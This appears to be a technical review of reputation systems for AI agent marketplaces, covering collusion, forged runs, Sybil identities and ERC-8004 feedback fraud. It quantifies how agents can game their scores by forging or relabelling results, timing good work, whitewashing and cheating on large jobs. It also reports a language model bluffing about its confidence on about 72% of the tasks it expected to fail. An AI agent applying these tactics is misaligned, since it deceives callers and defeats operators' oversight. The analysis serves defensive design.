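At p = 0.5, an agent with shares of 0.04 and 0.01 gets 0.02 before rescaling, while one with 0.025 for both gets 0.025. Unequal shares therefore lower the score of a popular but poor agent, and also that of an excellent agent that few callers have tried.

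Krishanamachari and Rajesh also prove two properties that matter for fairness. First, every agent keeps a minimum share of usage. In a market of 100 agents with equal priors and α = 0.85, a newcomer gets at least 0.0015, compared with an average of 0.01. Second, an agent's rank never falls when its recorded results improve and everything else stays the same, so a false report of success never lowers its rank either.

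### What the AgentRank-UC simulations found

The main simulation had 100 agents, three task types and 40 reporting periods of 200 calls each. Some agents were popular but mediocre, with a success rate of about 0.55, while others were excellent at one task but little known. After the first five periods, callers chose agents based on popularity, a noisy impression of their ability and their published rank, with a small chance of trying any agent. The rankings therefore affected the data used to compute later rankings.

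AgentRank-UC found better agents than usage alone and almost matched competence alone. The best method was a simple success rate that combined the reports of all callers. Krishanamachari and Rajesh treat it as an unrealistic ideal because real telemetry would be sparser and less honestly reported, and results would vary between callers. But the simulation also suggests a problem with keeping a separate estimate for each caller. It had 8,000 calls and about 30,000 combinations of caller, agent and task type, so most combinations must have had no calls. Pooling the counts for each agent would have made much better use of the data.

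A second experiment kept the telemetry fixed and varied the weight of usage. The quality of the top ten agents always fell between the results of ranking by competence alone and by usage alone. Combining them therefore never beat the better of the two, which contradicts the paper's claim that AgentRank-UC outperforms both.

Other experiments tested how the ranking responds to change. When a popular agent's success rate dropped by 20 points in the 18th period, the agent fell down the ranking faster with a half-life of four periods than with one of 16. A strong newcomer rose gradually with equal priors and sooner when the prior favoured newcomers.

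### A clique that calls itself

The last experiment added a clique of 5 to 10 colluding agents that preferred to call each other. Their success rate was about 0.5, and they were slightly slower and riskier than average. The table gives the range over the three task types after 36 periods.

| Ranking method | Clique's share of all rank | Average true success rate of the top ten outside the clique |
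|---|---|---|
| Usage alone | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Competence alone | 0.08 to 0.09 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Simple success rate | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.87 to 0.88 |

Krishanamachari and Rajesh conclude that AgentRank-UC resists collusion. It does so better than usage alone, but competence alone gave the clique less rank on every task, so adding usage made the ranking easier to manipulate. The simple success rate did best, but only because the simulated callers reported outcomes honestly. The last column excludes the clique, so it doesn't show whether any clique members reached the top ten.

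The paper also proves an upper limit on the clique's share of rank, but the limit can be very high. For 100 agents with equal priors, a clique of 10, α = 0.85, p = 0.5 and a competence share of 0.10 for the clique, the limit is 0.89 of all rank. It is this high partly because the proof allows for one outside agent holding nearly all the remaining competence. If competence were split equally within each group, the clique could get at most 0.46, still more than four times its share of the agents.

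The proof also assumes that collusion doesn't change the competence data, so it doesn't cover the easiest form of cheating, in which colluding agents call each other and the callers report every call as a success.

The assumption can fail even if every report is true. Suppose the clique's ten members call only each other, while the other 90 agents spread their calls evenly over all 100. With α = 0.85, the clique's usage share rises from 0.10 to 0.43. Its competence share also rises to 0.43 if its members are as good as everyone else and the competence equation uses the same teleport weight. If outside callers' experience gives each member only half the normal competence weight, the clique still gets a competence share of 0.31. Each caller's votes compare only the agents it has used, so members that never call agents outside the clique give all their competence votes to the clique, however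 poor its work is.

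## Calculating how far an agent can move its own score

If an operator computes scores only from records that the ranked agents can't write, edit or delete, two agents with identical records get identical scores, whatever they claim about themselves. Agent C's posterior, for example, is Beta(1, 1) whether it claims an accuracy of 99% or 9%. A claim can affect the score only by changing which runs take place or how someone else records them.

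### How claims can get back in

A verifier that reads the agent's own account of its work lets claims back in, as happened with the judges in *Gaming the Judge*.

An agent's claims about itself can also affect its score through the prior. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) starts each agent's beta distribution from the agent's stated confidence c, with a = κc and b = κ(1 − c), where κ is a small number of pseudo-counts. It then ranks agents by posterior mean minus half a standard deviation. Qiao argues that a false claim does limited harm because evidence overrides it after a number of runs proportional to κ. But the claim makes up all of the evidence before the first run and still makes up half of it after κ runs.

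With κ = 2, a claim of 0.99 gives C a score of 0.96, while A and B both score 0.78. Subtracting half a standard deviation barely lowers C's score, because a beta distribution with a mean near 1 has a small standard deviation. If C started from Beta(1, 1) instead, it would need 98 straight successes to reach a mean of 0.99. With the claimed prior, C's first failure would cut its mean to 0.66, but until then C could receive every task. Qiao assumes that the agents cooperate and don't act strategically, which may be reasonable for one company's own agents but not for an open marketplace.

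*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by computing reputation only from verified results. It keeps unverified claims in a separate channel and gives them less weight.

Even under such a rule, an agent's listing affects which tasks callers send it. C may get more invoices by overstating its skills, but if the invoices are ordinary and the verdicts are honest, the extra runs move its posterior towards its actual success rate.

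### Ways to raise a score without claims

An agent can still raise its score by doing better work, which the ranking should encourage. It can also choose easy tasks, exploit a weak verifier, carry over credit from an easier skill, register again to replace a bad record, add runs to its record, or time its good and bad work.

The agent can't write records itself, but a friendly caller can report successes that never happened. Krishanamachari and Rajesh also warn of callers who hide failures.

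Let m be an agent's posterior mean and M its evidence mass, so that the record contains mM successes, including pseudo-counts. Adding k false successes changes the mean to (mM + k)/(M + k), which is a rise of

k(1 − m) / (M + k).

Relabelling k failures as successes leaves the total unchanged and raises the mean by k/M. Setting the new mean equal to a target t and solving for k gives the number of false records the agent needs:

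- M(t − m)/(1 − t) added successes
- M(t − m) relabelled failures
- M(t − m)/t deleted failures

The table applies these formulas to the three invoice agents, rounding up to whole runs.

| Agent | Evidence mass | Mean | Rise from one added success | Added successes to reach 0.90 | Relabelled failures to reach 0.90 | Deleted failures to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.83 | 1.3 points | 8 | 1 | 1 |
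| B | 202 | 0.80 | 0.1 points | 208 | 21 | 24 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | 16.7 points | 8 | None to relabel | None to delete |

To reach a target score t, relabelling one failure as a success does as much as adding 1/(1 − t) successes, or ten when the target is 0.90, because added successes leave the old failures in the record. Protecting the verdicts on real runs therefore matters more, per run, than catching invented calls, but the audits in DOVIS are weakest at protecting those verdicts.

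B's long record makes its score hard to raise by forgery, but it also makes the score slow to reflect real improvement. If B's success rate rose to 95%, it would need about 416 new runs to reach a mean of 0.90. Even if B never failed again, it would need 208 runs, which is also how many successes it would have to forge to reach that mean.

### How cheaply a newcomer can take the lead

C needs only five forged successes to lead by mean. Four would give it a mean of 5/6, which ties with A, and a fifth would raise that to 6/7, or 0.86. To lead by lower bound, C needs ten, which is twice as many but still few. Ten forged successes raise its bound to 0.76, just above B's 0.75.

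The fitted prior Beta(14, 6) raises these figures to nine by mean and about 20 by lower bound. It gives C a better starting score but also more evidence mass, so each forged run has less effect.

Forging runs can cost very little. Suppose a call costs half a credit, the marketplace keeps 10% and C's developer also controls the caller. The developer gets back everything except the commission, so ten forged runs cost half a credit. Forging B's total of 208 runs would cost just over ten credits. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* gives as one condition for a trustworthy score that manipulating it must cost more than the manipulator can gain. A newcomer's score does not meet that condition at these prices.

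Existing registries are similarly easy to influence. *AgentValve* (2026) reports the same study's finding that one top-value rating lifts the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on each blockchain measured.

The ERC-8004 registry also accepts ratings far outside any normal scale. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, a single extra rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the mean to any target t. The most-rated agent in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero. A record that can only be 0 or 1 prevents this. One added run can never move the mean by more than 1/(M + 1), which is half a percentage point for B.

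An operator can make forgery harder by accounting for correlation between runs from the same caller. If that correlation is 0.3, the design effect means that one caller's runs, however many there are, count as at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent runs. C would then need at least two friendly callers to lead by mean and four to lead by lower bound, with seven runs from each. This limit gives little protection if one person can open four caller accounts.

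### Choosing when to succeed or stop

If the ranking doesn't discount older results, their order doesn't affect the final posterior, but an agent can still benefit by stopping at a good moment. Suppose C succeeds on 60% of invoices, never forges a run and faces rivals whose scores stay fixed. There is about a 9% chance that C will, through luck, have the highest posterior mean at some point. It could then refuse further invoices and keep its lead until another agent overtakes it.

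Forgetting gives recent runs more weight, so an agent that knows when an important caller will check the ranking can arrange its best results just beforehand. If we ignore the prior, an agent needs 14 straight successes to raise its score from 0.80 to 0.90 when λ = 0.95, and 693 when λ = 0.999.

The gain from false successes also fades. At λ = 0.95, it halves after 14 more runs at the agent's usual success rate. An agent that really succeeds 80% of the time would need half of all its records to be false successes to hold a score of 0.90 permanently, whatever the value of λ. A low λ therefore favours brief deception just before a valuable job.

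*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol in which agents jointly maintain a knowledge base. The protocol decays beta counts so that old reputation doesn't give an agent permanent authority. It also sets a minimum and a maximum for each agent's voting weight, which limits the influence an agent can gain by inflating its reputation.

### How much agents gain when a better score brings more work

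The forged-run counts don't account for the extra tasks that a better score brings. If the agent is less able than its score suggests, its failures on those tasks pull the score back down. Feng and colleagues analysed this process as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a program repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the results. Here the arms are agents, and choosing one means giving it a task.

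In the model, each agent tries to get as many tasks as possible and has a fixed budget for altering its results on the tasks it receives. When results are 0 or 1, turning a failure into a success uses one unit of the budget. The operator sees only the altered results.

The theorem covers Thompson sampling and two other common rules. The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, chooses the agent with the highest optimistic estimate, while ε-greedy usually chooses the highest average and occasionally a random agent. The operator's loss, called regret, is the total shortfall compared with always using the best agent. For K agents and T tasks, the expected loss under all three rules is at most of the order of

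max(total budget, K ln T).

The term K ln T is the usual loss from learning which agent is best when no agent cheats. Manipulation raises the order of the loss only when the total budget is of larger order than K ln T. If the budget grows more slowly than the number of tasks, the share of tasks that go to the best agent still approaches 100%.

An agent whose success rate is Δ below the best agent's can add b false successes to its record. After n runs, these raise its observed rate by b/n, so they make it look better than the best agent for only about b/Δ runs. Allowing for random variation, Feng and colleagues prove that under UCB the false successes can account for at most 3b/Δ of the tasks the agent receives. The operator loses an average of Δ successes on each of these tasks, so the total loss is at most 3b, whatever the size of Δ. For Thompson sampling, their limit is 6b.

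An agent whose success rate is ten percentage points below the best agent's could therefore gain up to 300 tasks under UCB from ten false successes, and callers would lose up to 30 successes. If ordinary learning would already have given the agent more tasks than this, the false successes don't raise the limit on how many it can get.

The bound is tight, so no better analysis could reduce its order. Under UCB, an agent's best strategy is to turn every result into a success from its first task until its budget runs out, whatever other agents do. When all the weaker agents do this, the loss grows in proportion to the total budget. The same strategy produces a matching loss under ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, but nobody has shown that it is the agents' best strategy under those algorithms. An operator who can run only a few audits should concentrate them on agents' early runs.

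Feng and colleagues also simulated three arms with average rewards of 5, 8 and 10 over 10,000 rounds. The loss rose roughly in line with the budget, and Thompson sampling lost less than the other two rules. Also giving the best arm a budget made little difference.

The theorem is more useful for showing how losses grow than for predicting their size. For an agent ten points below the best one, the full limit under UCB is 18,650 tasks when there are only 10,000, so it rules out nothing. Over a million tasks, the limit is about 28,000, or less than 3%. That limit is the same whether the agent fakes no results or 900.

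*Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to choosing several agents at once, as an orchestrator does when it splits a job. Its version of UCB requires the operator to know the largest budget any agent has. With K agents and T rounds, the loss is at most on the order of K ln T plus K times that largest budget. If only one agent out of 100 can fake results, and it can fake ten, the second term is 1,000, even though at most ten results can be faked in total.

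### Whether real telemetry fits the theorem

Several of the theorem's assumptions can fail in a marketplace.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| An agent can alter only its own results | A rival's accomplice reports a false failure |
| An agent alters results only on tasks it receives | A friendly caller invents extra calls |
| The total alteration has a fixed limit | A flaw in the verifier works on every run |
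| The number of agents stays the same | A developer registers copies of an agent |
| Each agent's success rate stays the same | An agent works well until a valuable job arrives |
| The algorithm assigns every task | Callers choose from a published list |

False failures do the most damage, and a single one would put B ahead of A by mean. In the earlier attacks that Feng and colleagues cite, an attacker who can also lower the best agent's results needs a budget of only order ln T to make the operator's loss under UCB and ε-greedy grow in proportion to T.

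Invented calls weaken the protection differently, by letting an agent fake results before it has won any real tasks. In the theorem, an agent must win a real task before it can fake a result, and the real tasks it wins gradually reveal its ability. If a friendly caller invents calls, C can collect ten successes before any honest caller tries it. C then starts in first place, although real tasks will still expose it eventually.

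*Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) models developers who register several copies of the same arm before the process starts. Each copy adds one to K and can receive exploratory tasks of its own, so a developer can get more work without altering any result.

When callers choose for themselves from a list, the exploration that the theorem relies on may stop. The proof for Thompson sampling also uses normal distributions, so it doesn't directly cover the beta version described earlier.

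### Exploiting an earned reputation

An agent with an entirely genuine record can still use it to cheat. Suppose a caller pays B 100 credits in advance for a job worth 200 ordinary invoices. B keeps the money and returns nonsense. The operator records one failure, and B's mean falls from 0.797 to 0.793.

The posterior put B's chance of failing the next run at about 20%, and one failure is consistent with that estimate. But the calculation uses the same chance of success for every run, and B chose to fail on the job where failing benefited it most. An agent capable of succeeding 95% of the time could deliberately fail 16% of its tasks and still keep a score of 0.80.

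More data doesn't solve this problem, because each failure lowers the score less as the evidence mass grows. A strong reputation may also reduce supervision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes value limits and mandatory oversight for low-trust agents, and minimal intervention for high-reputation ones. As *AgentValve* points out, a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose by relying on it.

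*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose business grows with both its score and the length of its record. In each period, the agent can work honestly and earn a fee f per unit of business, or cheat and take a larger share θ. If it cheats, it pays a fixed cost and starts again with almost no reputation.

A better reputation increases both the amount an agent can steal now and the future fees it would lose by stealing. If reputation changes very slowly, the value of all future fees per unit of business is f/(1 − β), where β is the value today of one credit earned next period. The temptation to steal therefore grows with reputation when θ is greater than f/(1 − β).

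In the paper's baseline settings, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06 and starting again costs 0.05. With β = 0.9, future fees are worth 0.60 per unit of business, less than the 0.70 an agent can steal. The next table applies the formulas for slowly changing reputations, with the maximum amount of business set to 1.

| Agent's current business | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and starting again |
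|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The agent would behave honestly while small and cheat once its business passed about 45% of the maximum. At β = 0.95, future fees are worth 1.20 per unit, and honesty is more profitable than cheating even for the largest agents. Gatta and colleagues link β to how often clients arrive, so reputation should discourage cheating more in a busy market than in one where jobs are rare.

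These figures come from a theoretical model with no random outcomes, and its formulas for slow change leave out the cost of doing good work. If extra effort barely affects an agent's reputation, the agent has little reputational reason to make it, so an established agent might let its quality slip without committing obvious fraud.

### Stakes and resets

A stake is a deposit that an agent loses if the operator proves that it cheated. In the example with β = 0.9, a stake of about 8% of the business entrusted to the agent would make honesty more profitable than cheating at every level of reputation. This assumes that locking up the money costs 3% of the stake per period and that the operator detects every fraud.

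The stake in this model grows with the agent's business. A fixed deposit paid at registration would become less adequate as the agent's reputation brought it larger jobs.

Stakes also make honest work more expensive. If locking up money costs more than 1 − β per period, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot of business. But Gatta and colleagues prove that when reputations change very slowly and honest work remains profitable, a larger stake never makes cheating worthwhile for an otherwise honest agent. Larger stakes also never increase the effort honest agents put into quality and may reduce it, which is a reason for an operator not to set them higher than necessary.

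In their numerical results, cheating was generally worthwhile at fewer levels of reputation when the agent had to start again than when it could continue with a damaged reputation. Adding one failure to B's 202 units of evidence barely damages its reputation, so after proven fraud an operator should remove the whole record or suspend the agent. A reset works only if the agent can't quickly regain the lost business under a new identity.

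### How forgetting changes the incentive

Forgetting makes a single failure lower the score more at first. If B's score is 0.80, one failure lowers it by 4 points at λ = 0.95, compared with 0.4 points when all 202 units of evidence count in full. But B recovers half of that loss after 14 runs at its usual success rate. An agent that receives a large job only once every few hundred runs could therefore cheat on every large job and recover its score before the next.

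Gatta and colleagues find no consistent benefit or harm from faster updating. Their formulas closely match the full model when reputation moves 0.1% of the way from its old value toward the new evidence each period. At 10% or 20%, temptation may rise with reputation over some ranges and fall over others. An operator could forget ordinary errors quickly but keep proven fraud on record permanently.

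Weighting runs by their value would make failure on a large job lower an agent's score more. If B's failed job counted as 200 invoices, its mean would fall to 0.40. But a friendly caller could exploit the same rule by reporting one false success of that size, which would raise B's mean to 0.90.

### Whether language models exploit a secure reputation

The game in which an agent reports its confidence offers some evidence of how a model behaves when its reputation is secure. Arghal and colleagues found that if a caller follows the usual rule of delegating on a high report, and would do so again even after a failure, then in the only equilibrium a strategic agent claims high confidence on every task. This holds however much the agent values future fees, because one failure doesn't reduce them.

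Where the theory predicted that the agent would always bluff, gpt-oss-120b bluffed on about 72% of the tasks it expected to fail. It didn't bluff more often partly because it underestimated how likely the caller was to delegate. It also expected to receive, on average, less than half of the next fee even when its reputation guaranteed that fee. A model that estimated both more accurately would have more reason to bluff.

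This experiment concerns claims, which a telemetry-based score doesn't use. But callers may still read an agent's confidence report before giving it a particular job, and a good score makes that report more believable.

Operators can limit the damage by comparing what an agent could steal from one job with what it would lose by cheating. Suppose B makes 2 credits of profit a day because of its reputation, and would need 30 days without profit to rebuild it. Losing that reputation would cost B about 60 credits. If B could steal 100 credits from a single job, the operator should require a stake of at least 40 credits or hold back that much of the payment until someone has checked the work.

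## Defending against false reports, collusion and new identities

When callers report the outcomes, an agent can still rise in the ranking if callers invent successes for it or failures for its rivals. Signatures tie these reports to an account and audits catch some of them, but neither stops a developer from opening another account.

False failure reports are most useful to agents already near the top, and they do most harm to rivals with short records. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, Agent C, which has no runs, would need five false successes to have the highest mean. To lead by reporting false failures instead, it would need nine against A and 121 against B. B would need 45 false successes to pass A, but one false failure in A's record would be enough.

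### Separating a report from the reporter's own rank

Many callers in these marketplaces are also ranked agents, so they report on their competitors. An impartial selection rule removes the direct incentive to lie, because no participant's report can affect whether that participant is chosen.

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2011) proved that when members of a group vote for one another, no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee a winner with any fixed share of the top candidate's votes. Suppose there are only two agents, X and Y, who vote for each other, and the rule picks X. If Y withdraws its vote, impartiality requires that Y still lose, even though Y now has the only vote.

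A randomized rule avoids this problem. It splits the group into two random halves and picks, from one half, the agent with the most votes from the other. The most popular agent is in the half being picked from with probability 1/2, and on average half of its voters are in the other half. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter of the most popular agent's votes. A version of the rule that selects many winners comes close to the highest possible vote total.

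A marketplace could divide developers at random into two groups and rank each group using only reports from the other group and from callers who have no agents of their own. B could then not improve its position by accusing A. If they were in the same group, the operator would ignore B's report on A, and if they were in different groups, A's fall would not move B up its list. However, the operator would discard about half of the reports that developers make about each other, and callers would get two lists that they can't directly compare.

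Impartiality applies to accounts, so it fails when one developer can easily open many of them. If B's developer opens ten caller accounts that nobody can link to B, they can all praise B and accuse A. Even if the operator treats these accounts as developers and assigns them to groups, about five will be in the group opposite B, and their praise will count. Two real developers can also agree to praise each other, and the deal works if the split separates them, which happens about half the time.

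### Weighing second-hand reports

A caller who has never used an agent can learn from callers who have, but must decide how much to trust their reports. *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) presents a Bayesian method for networks of computers, or nodes, that relay each other's data. Each node keeps two beta distributions about every other node, one for how often it misbehaves and one for how often its reports look false. Jøsang and Ismail had judged witnesses by how well they performed, but an agent that reads invoices accurately can still submit false reports about a rival.

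When a node receives a report from a witness, it applies a deviation test, comparing the reported average with its own current estimate. If the two differ by at least a set threshold, the node ignores the report, unless the witness has a good record for honesty. If the node accepts the report, it adds the reported counts to its own at a small weight (0.1 in the simulations). In both cases, it uses the test result to update the witness's honesty record. Nodes share only what they observed themselves, so second-hand information should not be counted again as new evidence. In a simulated network of 50 nodes, second-hand reports considerably shortened the time needed to find all the misbehaving nodes.

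Suppose a caller's estimate for Agent A is Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83, and the test's threshold is 0.2. A hostile witness's report of 20 failures in 20 runs fails the test. A report of 13 successes in 20 runs implies a mean of 0.64 and just passes. At a weight of 0.1, that report lowers A's mean to 0.80, and an identical report from a second account lowers it to 0.78, below B's. Buchegger and Le Boudec anticipated these stealthy lies and argued that each has very little effect, but the effects of several accounts can add up. They also describe witnesses who build trust by telling the truth, or by repeating what others report, and then start to lie. Forgetting old evidence limits how long such trust lasts.

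The test can reject honest reports too. If C gets 19 of its first 20 invoices right, a true report implies a mean of 0.91. The prior mean is 0.50, so a caller with a threshold of 0.2 would ignore the report. The test can also reject the first honest report that a good agent has gone bad. For this reason, Buchegger and Le Boudec only reduce the influence of witnesses whose reports deviate, and do not punish them.

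TRAVOS, which Teacy, Patel and colleagues introduced in 2006, judges witnesses by what happened after their earlier reports. A caller first relies on personal experience and asks others only if that is too thin. For each witness, the caller looks up past occasions when the witness gave a similar rating and checks how the rated agents then performed. This gives an estimate, ρ, of the probability that the present report is accurate. The caller then moves the mean and the standard deviation of the reported beta distribution towards those of the uniform distribution:

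adjusted value = uniform value + ρ × (reported value − uniform value).

The adjusted mean and standard deviation determine a new beta distribution, and the caller adds its counts to the others. Suppose a witness reports 20 successes in 20 runs for C. At ρ = 0.9, the report counts as about 14 successes and half a failure. At ρ = 0.2, it counts as 0.9 successes and 0.3 failures. Unlike the deviation test, TRAVOS can accept a surprising report from a reliable witness. But it needs a history of reports and later outcomes for each witness, which a new account doesn't have. A witness can also earn a high ρ by reporting accurately on other agents and then lie about C.

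### RAPS

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the deviation test to language-model agents. In its system, RAPS, agents exchange messages according to declared interests instead of a fixed plan. Each agent has a watchdog, a language model that checks the messages the agent receives and updates a beta distribution for each sender. The forgetting factor is 0.9, so the memory is about ten checks long. Agents stop passing work to others whose estimated rate of bad messages is 0.7 or more.

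In its deviation test, RAPS divides the difference between the two estimates by their combined standard deviation, so an agent with little evidence accepts reports that differ more from its own estimate. For the true report about C, the result is 1.4, which would pass a threshold of 2. A false report of 20 successes in 20 runs gives 1.6 and would also pass, so the scaled test can accept false praise of newcomers as well as true reports about them.

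The experiment used 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and replaced some agents' instructions with orders to lie.

| Honest and lying agents | Accuracy with Bayesian reputation | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 honest, 0 lying | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 honest, 1 lying | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 honest, 2 lying | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 honest, 3 lying | 83.0% | 33.3% |
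| 5 honest, 5 lying | 86.3% | 53.6% |

The gains are large, but they are weak evidence for the deviation test. The liars gave wrong answers to questions, which a watchdog can catch directly, and the comparison removes the whole reputation system rather than the deviation test alone. Second-hand reports are optional in RAPS, and the paper's pseudocode leaves them out. The formula for accepting witnesses also appears to contain an error, because as printed it admits those whose reports most often failed the test. The experiment does show that first-hand checks can protect a group even when liars outnumber honest agents. A marketplace would need a separate experiment in which agents do good work but lie about each other.

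### Limiting how much harm a witness can do

These filters reduce the effect of lies but don't guarantee a limit on the total damage. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an algorithm, the influence limiter, that guarantees such a limit. It works for systems that predict how much a user will like something, and it measures each rater's effect on those predictions.

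In a marketplace, the operator's own checked runs could take the place of the user. When a caller's report raises an agent's predicted success rate and the operator then checks a run, the caller gains credit if the report moved the prediction closer to the result and loses credit if it moved the prediction further away. Every account starts with a credit of c/n, and the algorithm scales down each report so that the damage it could do never exceeds the account's remaining credit. Each account can therefore do at most c/n of damage beyond the good it has already done, and an attacker with n accounts can do at most c in total, however the accounts coordinate. A caller who wants as much influence as possible does best by reporting honestly.

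To provide this protection, the algorithm ignores part of what honest newcomers report while they build up reputation. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of the order of log(n/c). With c = 1, preparing for 1,000 fake accounts instead of ten roughly triples the loss. They also proved that any algorithm with the same protection must have a loss of this order in the worst case, because an informed rater at first looks just like a lucky guesser. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a system is safe only if it ignores all raters.

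The limit covers only the immediate effect of a report. A false report that misleads later raters, or distorts how the software interprets their reports, may do further damage that the algorithm doesn't count.

### Christiano's protocol

The influence limiter needs trustworthy outcomes to compare reports with. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a guarantee for communities in which nobody can establish what happened. In its motivating example, Alice can pay 1 to do Bob a favour worth slightly more than 1 on average, but the favour sometimes has no effect. If Bob reports no benefit, the favour may have failed by chance, Alice may not have done it, or Bob may be lying. Callers and agents are in a similar position when only the caller sees the result.

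The protocol assigns every pair of users a probability that they should deal with each other, starting at 1. After each interaction, the users report what they gained, and a learning algorithm gradually lowers the probabilities between some groups of users and raises them within others, without identifying who is honest.

Let N be the number of users, T the number of proposed interactions and ρ the largest possible gain or loss from one. For every group of users who follow the protocol, the group's expected total payoff is at least what it would have earned by always dealing with its own members and never with outsiders, minus a loss of the order of

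ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3).

With k = T/N interactions per user, each dishonest user adds a loss on the order of ρ × k^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is 100ρ after 1,000 interactions per user. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce this loss below the order of ρ × k^(1/2), or about 32ρ in this example, because identifying dishonest users takes that much evidence. The loss includes both bad dealings with outsiders and good dealings between honest users that the protocol turned down.

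The guarantee holds however many users are dishonest, but it doesn't solve a marketplace's problem. It assumes verifiable identities, and Christiano states that the bounds are too weak to discourage an attacker who can create many accounts. Requiring a refundable deposit of at least ρ before each dealing with an established user might help. A caller can use the protocol to decide whether to accept a proposed agent, but not to rank several agents. Users can also gain by understating their benefits. With plausible settings, the guarantee becomes useful only after tens of thousands of interactions per user, although the protocol may do better in practice.

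### Dropping a bad record

An agent can also open a new account to discard its record, which is called whitewashing. This raises its score whenever its current score is below a newcomer's. Under the fitted prior Beta(14, 6), a newcomer's mean is 0.70. If established agents' scores matched their true success rates, about 47% of them would score higher by registering again.

A lower starting score reduces this share. If newcomers started from Beta(10, 10), with a mean of 0.50, only about 3% of agents would gain. But callers would underrate honest newcomers for longer. A newcomer that succeeds 90% of the time would need about 60 runs to reach a mean of 0.80, compared with 20 under the fitted prior.

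In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that some disadvantage to newcomers is unavoidable when people can change their names for free. In their model, players meet at random, choose whether to cooperate and occasionally make mistakes. Cooperation survives if established players treat newcomers poorly for a while, because anyone who changes names must go through that treatment again. In a large population, no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. An entry fee would let players trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out those who expect to earn little. The paper also proposes free identities that each person can obtain only once, which requires someone to check who has already received one.

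Sorting by the lower credible bound imposes strict dues on newcomers, because an agent with a Beta(1, 1) prior starts at 0.05. Hardly any agent would gain immediately by registering again. But even if every run is real and every verdict correct, a developer can keep trying new identities and abandon each one at its first failure. As with forged runs, ten successes in a row put a newcomer ahead of B. An agent that succeeds only 60% of the time has a 0.6% chance of starting with such a streak, so its developer would need about 165 identities and 411 runs on average to get one.

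A registration fee makes this strategy more expensive because the developer must pay for all 165 identities, while an honest developer pays once. The operator can also limit how many trial tasks newcomers get, but this makes honest newcomers wait longer. Linking new accounts to old ones through payment details, hosting or code would target whitewashing more precisely, but a careful developer can change all three.

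### Why symmetric scores can't stop fake identities

Changing the formula can't protect a reputation score from Sybil identities if the score depends only on the pattern of reports between accounts. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman (2005) call a reputation function symmetric if it uses only this pattern and ignores which accounts the reports come from. They prove that no symmetric function can resist Sybil identities unless it is trivial, such as one that gives everyone the same score.

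In the proof, the developer of a low-ranked agent wants to match the leader's score, and creates a fake copy of every account in the marketplace, with the same reports between the copies as between the originals. The accounts and reports now form two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give the leader the same score as the leader's copy, which the developer owns.

A posterior computed from all callers' pooled reports is symmetric, and so is AgentRank-UC with equal priors. In simulation, the latter gave a colluding clique more than its share of rank.

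The theorem leaves three kinds of defense open. It assumes that accounts and reports cost nothing, so a defense could still make an attack too expensive. It doesn't apply to outcomes that the operator records and verifies directly, because fake accounts can't supply those. And it doesn't cover asymmetric functions, which start from accounts that someone already trusts. Cheng and Friedman proved that some asymmetric functions resist Sybil identities, including ones that measure how much trust can flow along paths from a fixed starting account.

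### Feedback on ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent registries, has none of these protections. Its scores come from feedback that any account can submit, not from telemetry. The contract does prevent an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, but a developer can get around this by using a new account.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* looked for coordinated reviewers in the feedback up to May 13, 2026, by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagging groups with a common source.

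| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of scored feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

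Shared funding doesn't prove common control, since one service may fund the accounts of many unrelated people. But accounts in the largest groups also behaved alike, moving through long lists of agents and giving them the same scores and tags. One reviewer on Base submitted 1,181 records about a single agent.

The flagged feedback included low scores as well as praise. Among agents that still had other feedback after it was removed, the removal lowered the median Ethereum agent's score by 11.0 points but raised the median score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. The study does not establish whether the low scores were attacks on rivals or came from carelessly written software.

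A single false record costing $0.0027 lifts the median rated agent on Base past the trust threshold of 90, so an attacker needs very little profit to cover the cost. The median agent there had received about $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of the false record. The study did not measure whether manipulation led anyone to lose money.

The study recommends that the registry use medians or trimmed means, limit the influence of each group of accounts that share a funder, and require evidence of a real interaction. Proof of payment alone would add little protection, because a developer can pay its own agent from a second account.

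### Anduin

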